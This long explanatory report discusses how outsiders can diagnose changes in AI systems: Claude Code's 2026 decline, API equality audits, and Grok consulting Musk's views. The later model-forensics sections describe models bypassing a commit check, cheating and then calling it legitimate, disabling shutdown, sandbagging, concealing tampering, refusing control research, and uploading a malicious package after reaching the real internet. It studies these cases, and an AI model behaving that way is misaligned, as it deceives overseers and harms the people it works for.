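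Vanik wrote a small program that detected phrases Claude used to make excuses or stop early, such as "good stopping point", and forced it to continue. The program caught 173 cases in the 17 days after March 8 and none before. This contrast, one of the most striking in the report, is weaker evidence than it looks because Vanik added each phrase after seeing Claude use it. The earlier zero may partly reflect that nobody was counting. Searching the February transcripts for the same phrases would show whether Claude was already using them.

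Vanik's report also tests the popular theory that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times. After March 8, the median signature was 8.8 times as long in the best hour of the day as in the worst, compared with 2.6 times before. The report treats this as evidence of rationing, but the best hour, 1 a.m. Pacific time, contained only 13 reasoning blocks, and the next best only 50. Without those two hours the ratio is 2,616 to 988, or about 2.6, the same as before. Reasoning was shortest in the early evening, which may have been a busy time for Anthropic's servers, but we can't tell from one person's logs whether the servers or his evening tasks were responsible.

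### What the postmortem explained

On April 23, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had gotten worse and named the three causes described earlier: two deliberate choices (the lower default reasoning effort and the instruction to write less) and a caching bug. The table lists them with the two other changes involved in the dispute.

| Change | Dates (2026) | Cause | Overlap with Vanik's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
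| Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking | From February 9 | Deliberate setting, possibly with learned behavior | Nearly all |
| Lower default effort | March 4 – April 7 | Deliberate policy | Four weeks |
| Hidden reasoning text | Phased in March 5 – 12 | Deliberate policy | Four weeks |
| Caching bug | March 26 – April 10 | Infrastructure bug | One week |
| Limits on length | April 16 – 20 | Deliberate instruction with an unwanted effect | None |

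The postmortem therefore supports the complaint in general but explains little of the decline Vanik reported. Files read per edit had already fallen to about 3 before the first of the three changes. Vanik also said he had been using maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. If he did so throughout March, the lower default could not have affected him.

The caching bug shows why a gradual decline in quality can be hard to trace. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so it can see why it made each change. Anthropic also caches recent conversations so that the next message takes less processing. The cache expires after an hour without activity, so engineers decided to delete old reasoning at that point rather than process it again. But the code repeated the deletion on every later turn, leaving Claude with only its latest block of reasoning. If the user sent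 a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. Claude continued working but lost track of why it had made its earlier decisions.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic's staff struggled to reproduce it because an internal experiment interfered and a separate change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic described sessions left idle for an hour as a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

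An outsider could have found this bug in old transcripts by comparing sessions with and without an hour's break. From March 26, Claude should have become forgetful only in sessions with a break, and only after the break. A change in the weights or in the default effort would not produce that pattern. Vanik's tables group his sessions by date and by hour of the day, which would have mixed sessions with and without a break.

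Another log analysis shows that two causes can produce the same symptom. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a programmer's account of the episode, describes how Sean Swanson examined 119,866 requests to find out why users were reaching their usage limits so quickly. Until March 5, every cached conversation was kept for an hour. From March 8, between 83% and 93% of new cache entries lasted only five minutes. An Anthropic employee confirmed that the change was deliberate and argued that it saved money overall. The postmortem later said that the caching bug had probably drained usage limits, and *Thinking Depth Regression* then withdrew its theory of a deliberate change. That withdrawal may have gone too far, because a bug that arrived on March 26 can't explain a shift in early March, and the policy and the bug could each have drained users' limits.

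Cherny had also described a problem that the postmortem doesn't mention. In a later comment, he said he had read five transcripts from a user whose requests all specified high effort. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning and suggested turning it off. The user tried this and soon reported more bad results. Anthropic may have dropped the theory or traced the missing reasoning to another fault, but it hasn't said publicly which.

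Benchmarks gave little warning of the problems. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce them at first, and *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary from early April, reports that a public tracker that tested Claude Code daily still rated it normal. The instruction to write less, which limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in a final answer, passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

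A drop of a few percentage points is hard to detect from outside. Suppose an update reduces the share of benchmark tasks a coding agent completes from 70% to 67%. A tester would need about 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If a tracker runs 50 tasks a day, its daily score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so daily variation would hide the drop. If the rate fell to 60%, about 350 tasks per version would be enough.

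Some outside measurements reported in the press did not bear on whether Claude had recently declined. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites tests by the security company Veracode in which the newest Claude model introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. OpenAI's models did better, at around 30%, but two older Claude models had scored 51% and 50%, nearly the same as the newest one.

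The postmortem also left the question of motive open. Many users suspected that Anthropic had reduced reasoning because it was short of computing power. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), published before the postmortem, reported that Anthropic denied degrading its models to serve demand. Anthropic did tell Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, and it had openly introduced stricter usage limits at those times. Cherny said that Anthropic lowered the default in response to complaints about how many tokens Claude used, while the postmortem emphasized long waits. Less reasoning shortens waits, makes users' limits last longer and saves Anthropic computing power, so outsiders can't tell from the choice alone which benefit mattered to Anthropic. An internal record of the decision-makers' discussions might show which one did.

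Outsiders can more easily check whether Anthropic concealed the lower default. *The Claude Code Nerf* says the change appeared in no release notes, while an Anthropic spokesperson said it was in the public changelog and Cherny said a pop-up announced it. Anyone with a dated copy of the changelog or a screenshot of the pop-up could settle part of the disagreement without access to Anthropic's records.

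### Different behavior and lost ability

Reading fewer files is a change in behavior but not necessarily a loss of ability, since a model that knew a project well might need to read less. Vanik's count of interruptions is closer to a measure of quality, though it also depends on his patience.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. The June version of GPT-4 scored far lower on several tasks, and many readers wrongly took this change in behavior as proof that OpenAI had made the model less capable.

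One task was to say whether a number was prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the original test used only primes. When they added composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Always answering "prime" scores 100% on a list of primes and always answering "not prime" scores 0%, but both score 50% on a list that is half primes and half composites. The original test had detected a real change in which answer the model guessed.

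Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers and still found the June version did worse. They attributed part of the difference to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. This too is a change in behavior, though anyone who relied on such prompts would have received worse answers.

The study also counted how often the models' code ran without editing. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. A chat window uses these marks to display code neatly, but they cause an error if someone runs the whole reply as a program. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test had not checked whether the code itself was correct. The new marks were still a serious problem for a company that fed replies straight into other software. An investigator can check whether the code got worse or only its formatting changed by removing the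 marks and running the code again.

Neither finding showed why the behavior had changed. OpenAI could have trained the model to format code for chat, or the formatting could have been a side effect of other training.

### Testing what an API serves

Statistical tests can detect a change without anyone first deciding what "worse" means. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and customers can rarely see how each company runs them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check whether a company's API gives the same distribution of answers as the weights published by the model's developer.

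The auditor chooses a set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. They then collect about ten answers to each prompt from the API and ten from a trusted copy of the model, using the same temperature and maximum length. Answers will vary within both groups because sampling is random, so the auditor tests whether answers from different groups differ more than answers from the same group.

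To compare two answers, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character or token. It then combines the averages:

distance = (match within the trusted group) + (match within the API group) − 2 × (match between the groups)

Suppose the prompt is "Flip a coin", and the trusted model returns "heads" half the time while the API returns it 80% of the time. Two answers from the trusted model match with probability 0.5, and two from the API match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An answer from the trusted model matches one from the API with probability 0.5. The distance is therefore 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If both returned "heads" half the time, the distance would be zero.

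With small samples, the distance will rarely be zero even when the models are identical. The auditor can therefore pool all the answers to each prompt, randomly split them into two new groups and recalculate the distance, repeating the split perhaps a thousand times. If the real distance is larger than 99% of the distances from the random splits, chance is unlikely to explain it.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some were quantized, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. Others had a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a company recognize text from its own service. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. It detected nearly every substitution of a different model, except swaps between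 closely related models in Meta's Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

They also fine-tuned a Llama model, meaning they trained it further. Even when they trained it on computer code, the test detected a difference in how the model continued Wikipedia passages. Training for one purpose had slightly changed the model's behavior elsewhere, which is one way that behavior nobody chose ends up in a model's weights.

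In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful, but still found that 11 of the 31 services differed from what Meta had published. Their threshold was strict enough that they would expect fewer than one false alarm if all 31 were faithful.

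The results describe services from 2024, which the companies may since have changed. Passing was also no guarantee of identical weights. Together.ai disclosed that it quantized models, yet its services passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of the company, which the paper declares, adding that none of the tested companies knew about the work before publication.)

A dishonest provider could make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. In the coin example, if a provider sends 10% of requests to the altered model, its overall rate of "heads" is 53%, and the distance falls from 0.18 to 0.0018. In general, substituting a fraction *f* of the answers multiplies the distance by *f*², so at 10% an auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers. Cai and colleagues (2025) examined this tactic and quantization in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, and concluded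 that text-only tests have trouble detecting either.

A provider could also recognize an audit and send those requests to the real model, and auditors who repeat the same 25 prompts are fairly easy to recognize. A newer method by Zhu and colleagues, which *DiFR* (2025) summarizes, needs only one answer per prompt from the API. For each prompt, the auditor generates about 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model and uses that copy's token probabilities to rank the API's answer among them. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. If the API's answers cluster near either end, the API is probably serving something else.

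When an API discloses token probabilities, outsiders can detect much smaller changes than they could from the answers alone. Suppose a model gives the word "yes" a probability of 0.62 one week and 0.58 the next. Someone who sees only the answers needs about 2,300 from each week to detect the change reliably. Someone who sees the probabilities might need only a few dozen readings to average out small variations caused by server load. An outsider can track a service cheaply by sending one short prompt every hour and recording the probability of the first token. However, many companies don't disclose these probabilities.

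*DiFR* distinguishes tests that compare distributions from checks that use a shared sampling seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. An auditor who has the seed and the model's weights can recreate a particular answer and compare it with the original token by token, allowing for small numerical differences. This can expose a problem in an individual answer, but the provider has to cooperate.

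None of these methods works as well for closed models such as Claude, because outsiders have no trusted copy of the model to compare with the API. They can compare the API only with its own past answers, which reveals a change but not whether the original was what the company advertised. Tests of the API would also have missed all three faults in Claude Code, since Anthropic said the API was unaffected. But finding the API unchanged while Claude Code got worse would have suggested that the harness was at fault.

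### Explaining a difference

When a test detects a difference, the cause could be a cost-saving measure, a mistake or a different model. Each requires different follow-up checks.

| Possible cause | Policy or bug? | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized weights | Usually policy | Whether the answers match a copy that the auditor quantizes |
| A different model | Policy, or a routing bug | Whether the answers match some other model more closely |
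| Wrong sampling settings | Either | Whether answers are too uniform or too varied |
| Reused answers to similar questions | Policy | Whether small changes in wording produce identical answers |
| Added or damaged instructions | Either | Whether the difference depends on the topic or format |

Perplexity's services failed every test, but their outputs only narrow down the possible causes. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, the original Llama model invented a different publisher or date on different tries. In the examples that Gao and colleagues printed, Perplexity's version gave "St. Martin's Press, 1988" every time. The researchers had requested the standard temperature, but a lower one could make answers this uniform, as could further training. If the temperature was lower, Perplexity might have reduced it to make answers more consistent, or its software might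 have ignored the customer's setting.

The size of the difference doesn't identify the cause either. One Perplexity service's answers differed from the original Llama model's about as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. This doesn't show that Perplexity was serving GPT-3.5 Turbo, because two models can differ from Llama by the same amount and still differ from each other. To support an accusation of substitution, an auditor would have to show that the answers closely match those of a particular other model.

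A difference between two services' outputs also doesn't mean that one gives worse answers. On a coding test, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between how much two services' outputs differed and the gap in their accuracy. Sometimes both services did badly but made different mistakes. In one comparison, Perplexity's model wrote incorrect code, while a heavily quantized copy produced nonsense full of exclamation marks. This contrast is also evidence that this kind of quantization had not caused the change in Perplexity's model.

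### Testing the claim that it was a bug

When a company names the cause itself, outsiders can test that claim by looking at who was affected. Twitter, for example, sometimes blamed bugs when users complained of shadowbanning. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2021) asked what pattern of restrictions bugs would produce.

"Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning" examines data on millions of Twitter profiles, including which ones had limited visibility and which users interacted with one another. If a bug strikes accounts at random, people who interact with a restricted user should be no more likely than anyone else to be restricted. But restricted accounts clustered together, so the paper concludes that random bugs are a statistically unlikely explanation. A model in which restrictions spread between connected users, like an infection,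 fitted the data better.

An invented example shows why clustering can be strong evidence. Suppose Twitter restricts 2% of accounts, and a user interacts with 50 others. If restrictions are random, on average one of those 50 will be restricted, and the chance that ten or more are is about 1 in 20 million. Among a million users with 50 contacts each, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding even one such case, so finding several dozen would rule out random restrictions.

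But real bugs often don't affect users at random. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault kept affecting the same users, and its 2026 caching bug affected people who left sessions idle. If a fault in Twitter's software had affected only posts in Turkish, the restricted accounts would have clustered because Turkish speakers mostly talk to one another. A spam filter that had learned to treat a harmless slang word as a sign of spam would also have restricted groups of friends who used it, even though no one at Twitter had chosen to restrict them. Clustering is therefore overwhelming evidence against a random bug, but it may be about as likely under a deliberate rule as under a learned error.

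Outsiders can next check what the affected accounts have in common besides knowing one another. If they all use an old version of the app, or joined in the same week, a bug becomes more plausible. If they use different apps and languages but discuss the same political subject, a rule or a trained filter is more likely. Outsiders can also compare restricted users with their unrestricted contacts, who share much of the same language and social circle, to see how else they differ.

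The same method works for chatbots if enough users pool their records. If a company says that a bug caused its chatbot to refuse questions about an election, users can compare the refusals by app version, region, time and candidate. If every version of the app refuses questions about only one candidate, the company would need to explain how a bug could affect questions about only that candidate. The pattern would not prove that someone chose the refusals, since the model could have learned the imbalance.

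## Experiments that change the prompt or the setting

Outsiders who still have access to a system can run a counterfactual test, in which they change one thing in the question or the setting and see whether the behavior changes. In July 2025, Simon Willison tried this on xAI's new model, Grok 4, which sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own.

### Grok and Musk's opinions

In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and requesting a one-word answer. Grok's displayed chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, included the statement that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence." Grok then searched X for his posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

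Another user had noticed that the wording mattered. When Willison changed "who do you" to "who should one", Grok didn't search for Musk's views. It ran five other searches and, although asked for one word, wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok also consulted Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not on the best type of mango.

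The system prompt was the most obvious possible cause, so Willison asked Grok for it. The text Grok returned didn't mention Musk, and it included an instruction to find sources representing all sides of a controversial question. The prompt also allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to anyone who explicitly asked, which suggested to Willison that xAI wasn't trying to hide them. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so when someone asked for its opinion, it often looked up Musk's. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended".

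xAI soon gave a similar explanation. By July 13 it had added a note to the prompt saying that basing Grok's preferences on its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". The note promised a fix to the underlying model. Two days later, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI also told the model to rely on its "independent analysis".

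Willison described only one run of his own with each wording. If Grok looked up Musk 60% of the time regardless of wording, he would have had a 24% chance of seeing the search with "you" and not with "one" (0.6 × 0.4). Other users' reports help, but people are more likely to post a screenshot of Grok looking up Musk than of Grok behaving normally. Ten runs of each wording would have been far more convincing. If Grok had looked up Musk in nine runs with "you" and one with "one", a difference that large would arise by chance in about one of every 900 such experiments.

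When one user asked the original question, Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". This fits Willison's explanation fairly well. A model looking for its own opinion might check its past posts as well as its owner's, while a model trained to agree with Musk would be less likely to check its own.

The experiment couldn't rule out a deliberate choice in training. xAI might have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk, which would be policy. Or it might have trained Grok on so many of his posts that the model learned to treat him as an authority, which might be an accident. The promised fix to the model suggests the cause was in the weights. But xAI's description of the behavior as undesired is weak evidence that nobody had wanted it, just as announcing a bug would be. The Decoder noted that xAI had not published a system card, a document describing how a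 developer trained and tested a model, so outsiders had little to compare with xAI's account.

Another edit could have tested Willison's guess more directly. A programmer using Grok through the API could have told it that it was another company's assistant. If it had then stopped looking up Musk, its beliefs about its identity would probably have been the cause. If it had continued, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the model might have learned to defer to Musk or might still have recognized itself as Grok.

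### Model forensics

Researchers have begun to investigate such cases more systematically under the name model forensics, which means finding out why a model did something after someone has caught it. In *Model Incrimination* (2026), Kroiz, Singh, Rajamanoharan and Nanda propose a two-step protocol. Investigators read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about its reasons, then test them by changing the prompt or the setting. Because nobody knows the true reasons, Kroiz and colleagues look for several independent experiments that support the same conclusion.

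The right fix depends on why the system misbehaved. Suppose a coding agent inserts a bug into the software that monitors it. If the agent was confused, clearer instructions might be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it may look for a way around whatever rule the developer adds next.

Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to make a company's funding email to investors as persuasive as possible. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client, a security agency in Myanmar, used the company's product to track an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs. Singh and Kroiz then changed parts of the scenario to find out why.

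| Change to the scenario | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The legal review contains nothing troubling | 0% |
| The ethical content is gone (the product tracks vehicles, not people) | 35% |
| The prompt no longer mentions an automated workflow | 51% |
| The review says investors face no risk | 54% |
| The review says the operations are lawful | 56% |
| The company works in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
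| A warning says disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
| Several factors are gone at once | About 3% |

Ethical concerns had the largest effect of any single factor, but they clearly weren't the model's only reason. Testing factors one at a time can also hide the effects of some. Moving the company to Sweden made little difference by itself, but it reduced disclosure from 19% to 3% after Singh and Kroiz had removed several other reasons to disclose, including a cue that the email was misleading. If either of two reasons is enough to make a model act, removing only one may change nothing.

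The recipient mattered even more than the ethical content. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, but in only 29% of those to a reporter, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. Singh and Kroiz conclude that it was mainly protecting people who might make a financial decision based on the email. That seems plausible, but the model may have been following ordinary business norms, since people normally raise legal problems with a company's board and not with a landlord.

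*Model Incrimination* also tested an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by asking it to set up a type checker to run before every commit (a saved change to the code) and then commit a small file. A type checker is a program that finds errors such as text where a number should be. The code already contained many errors, so the checker blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model used a workaround that violated its instructions instead of fixing the errors. In its chain of thought, it remarked on how much work the fixes would be.

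If the model was avoiding effort, it should have cut corners less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have said that leaving the errors alone was correct when the researchers asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The researchers therefore concluded that the model was inclined to avoid work.

They also checked whether the model tried to hide the shortcut. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, and the narrowest option would have missed the shortcut. The model was no more likely to choose the narrow review after taking the shortcut than after doing the job properly. This suggests that it wasn't concealing anything, but the evidence is weaker than that from the experiment with fewer errors. The model might have suspected a test, failed to see that the narrow option would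 help it, or had some other reason to prefer a broad review.

### Alarming behavior with a dull cause

The same methods have shown that some frightening behavior had an ordinary explanation. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported that models sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut them down. The models were solving a series of math problems when they were warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Many people would interpret this as a desire to survive.

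In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined a similar scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions didn't mention a shutdown, the model correctly went straight on to the next problem in only 7% of runs. When instructed to allow a shutdown, it did so in 84%. In the remaining runs, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to finish the math or save its progress. It had two conflicting instructions and no indication of which mattered more.

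The researchers then told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when they added that they would wipe it from the machine and replace it with a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't resist in any of more than 500 runs either. When the shutdown came after the math was finished, all three models complied even without the clearer instructions.

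A model that never resists in a thousand independent runs may still resist occasionally. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate of resistance is about 0.3%, or 3/*n* for *n* runs without a failure. That limit applies only to the exact wording tested. Palisade still saw some resistance when it tried different clarifications, and Google DeepMind confirmed that these were less effective than its own.

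A commenter on the study rejected "ambiguity" as the diagnosis, arguing that the model had inferred that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, and that the new instruction merely outweighed this reasoning. Developers can't write an instruction for every harmful step that might be useful to a model. One of the researchers replied that the results were consistent with a model pursuing only its current task, and that the scenario no longer provided much evidence of a general drive for self-preservation. Both agreed that the conflict between shutting down and finishing the math triggered the resistance, but they disagreed about how much to worry about situations the experiment had not tested.

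Singh and Kroiz found a similar cause for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. They gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test along with a document stating that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would be trained to forget what it had learned. R1 deliberately failed in 60.5% of runs, apparently to protect itself. But in its chain of thought, it repeatedly considered whether the developers wanted it to fail. After Singh and Kroiz made changes to clarify that they weren't asking for a low score, sandbagging fell to 4.2% in R1 and from 31.6% to zero in o3. One change moved the threat into a list of past revisions, which might also have made it less noticeable, so I expect leaving the threat in place would be a fairer test of self-preservation.

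Refusals can be just as misleading. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether three Claude models would sabotage research into controlling future AI systems. None did, but two often refused to help, which could look like an attempt to protect their successors. Anthropic later examined similar refusals in a newer model and suggested that the model may have mistaken the requests for attempts to trick it.

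Mundane explanations can also be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected. Anthropic first said the models appeared to have believed their targets were simulated, because they repeatedly wrote this in their chains of thought.

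Anthropic then edited the record of the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and reran the model from several points. At one point, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued the attack about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package. Anthropic now attributes the incident partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. An infrastructure bug gave the model access to the internet, but learned behavior explains much of what it did with that access.

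### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Small edits can also expose a pattern that no single user would notice. The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs while varying an irrelevant phrase in the system prompt. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19% of the programs had serious vulnerabilities when the prompt contained no such phrase, compared with 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

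R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. R1 often planned the program in detail in its chain of thought, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without DeepSeek's app or API, so these refusals must have come from the weights. The users who had seen R1's refusals disappear outside the app had evidently tried different questions.

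CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative traits, which then affected its code. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behavior makes a model behave badly elsewhere. The refusals could then be policy while the insecure code is an accident, even though the same words trigger both. VentureBeat nevertheless wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", which implies an intention that CrowdStrike had not found.

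R1 may instead write worse code whenever a prompt contains an unusual detail, or it may treat a request involving Tibet as a classroom exercise. Researchers could test this by substituting places that are just as rare in programming requests but not politically sensitive in China, such as Bhutan. The grading could also be biased. CrowdStrike used a language model to judge the code, and its verdicts on whether code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of 85 samples. Random mistakes would usually make a real difference look smaller, but if the judge could see the word "Uyghur" in a program, it might have graded that program differently. Removing such words before grading would prevent this.

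### How many runs are enough

The difference between 19% and 27.2% is large enough to matter to a programmer but small enough to arise by chance in a modest experiment. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (called 80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of runs needed for each version of the prompt is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

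Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For CrowdStrike's figures, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.082² ≈ 410

Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs.

| Rates to distinguish | Runs needed with each version |
|---|---|
| 65% and 35% (disclosure with and without the ethical content) | About 40 |
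| 19% and 27.2% (vulnerable code without and with Tibet) | About 410 |
| 65% and 59% (disclosure in Myanmar and Sweden) | About 1,000 |
| 19% and 21% | About 6,300 |

For each version of the prompt, CrowdStrike gave R1 the same 50 tasks five times each, for a total of 250 runs. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, an experiment of that size would have only about a 59% chance of detecting the difference. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 3% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.03). That would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison, but CrowdStrike tested 121 versions. If none of the phrases had an effect, about six of the 120 comparisons with the baseline would still be significant at the 5% level.

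CrowdStrike found significant effects for several subjects that China's government considers sensitive, which is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone. Combining all the prompts that mention Tibet would give a better estimate of the Tibet effect. CrowdStrike's headline figure, a rise in risk of "up to 50%", may also be too high, because the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect.

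The five attempts at each task aren't fully independent either, because some tasks are harder to program securely than others. Researchers can allow for this by comparing the two versions task by task. If R1 refuses 45% of requests, 250 runs produce only about 138 programs, and the tasks it accepts may not be typical.

An outsider with a small budget should look for large effects first. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that found odd behavior in ordinary conversations and tried 5 to 15 edits to explain each case, with 30 responses to each prompt. For example, Google's Gemma model misdescribed the range of a function whose parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min", and renaming them "a" and "b" affected how often it made the mistake. In the test questions created from these experiments, an edit counts as effective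 only if it changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. With 30 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 13 points, so a gap between the two thresholds is sensible.

Karvonen and colleagues also asked language models to predict which edits would work. Models with tools for reading Gemma's internal activity did no better than models given only the transcript. If an outsider can run the edited prompt, the result is better evidence than a prediction.

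### Where these tests mislead

Even a small edit usually changes several things. Replacing "you" with "one" removed the request for Grok's own opinion, but it also turned a question about allegiance into a question about what people ought to do. Replacing people with vehicles in the legal review removed an ethical problem, but it probably also reduced the investors' legal and reputational risks. Singh and Kroiz checked this edit by asking the model to justify its changes to the email. References to human rights disappeared, but 26% of the justifications still mentioned ethics, so the edit had not removed all the ethical content.

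Testing several edits aimed at the same cause is safer than testing one, especially if the edits have different side effects. Researchers can also vary many factors at once. For *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI randomly switched 12 features of 11 scenarios on and off in more than 600,000 runs with 23 models. This let it estimate each feature's effect across many combinations of the others, which reduces the risk of missing a factor like the move to Sweden.

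About half of the changes in behavior came from features that should matter to a model pursuing its own goals, such as a conflict with its operators, and the rest came from features such as the date or a clearer instruction. The institute cautions that choosing different features could have produced a different split. A conflict of goals multiplied the odds of bad behavior by about 1.5, which would raise a rate of 20% to about 27%. But the institute couldn't tell whether the conflict gave models a motive or only drew their attention to an opportunity.

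It isn't always clear what counts as bad behavior. In one scenario, a model learns that its parent company is spying on a competitor and can report this to someone who claims to work for the US Department of Justice. *Propensity Inference* (2026), the paper on these experiments, acknowledges that a well-meaning model might report it.

A model's stated reasons can suggest hypotheses but can't reliably confirm them. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its changes to the funding email, it cited investor protection in every run that disclosed the surveillance, but cited ethics in only 84% of them. Yet removing the ethical content had a larger effect than removing the risk to investors. When Singh and Kroiz asked it to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, so its account depended on how they asked.

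Kimi K2 Thinking gave an even less consistent account in a guessing game. It had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and in 76.8% of runs it cheated by opening the file that contained the answer. When Singh and Kroiz asked it afterwards whether this was legitimate, it answered yes about 80% of the time, but it never answered yes when they described the same act in the third person.

Reading the chain of thought can still suggest an explanation that investigators would not have considered. Singh and Kroiz gave DeepSeek R1 a note from an earlier copy of itself, which said that the copy had secretly made a test easier in order to keep AI out of autonomous weapons. R1 concealed this from the testers in 46.9% of runs. It often reasoned that it should be consistent with the earlier copy because they were the same model. When the note came from a human whistleblower instead, R1 concealed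 the tampering in only 7.4% of runs. Ethical objections to weapons would not by themselves explain such a large drop.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the question of whether the warning was part of the real puzzle in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply, and in 89% of such runs when the instructions told it to allow a shutdown. The AI Security Institute built a more realistic imitation of a coding agent's working environment. Claude models couldn't reliably distinguish real users' tasks run there from actual use, but they could still recognize the institute's safety tests, apparently from the tasks themselves. An outsider can reduce this problem by starting with a real conversation where the behavior occurred and changing as little as possible.

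Researchers can also try many prompts until one produces or removes a behavior, so readers need to know how many they tried. If the hundredth instruction they try is the first to stop a model from resisting shutdown, that is much weaker evidence about what caused the resistance than if the first instruction had worked.

Like fault localization, even a well-designed experiment rarely shows whether the developer wanted the behavior. DeepSeek V3.2 never disclosed the surveillance in the funding scenario, so Kimi K2.5's disclosures probably reflect something specific to its training. Moonshot might have trained it to warn investors or to be honest in general, or might never have considered the question. The experiments could give the same results in all three cases.

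## Inspecting prompts, code, training data and weights

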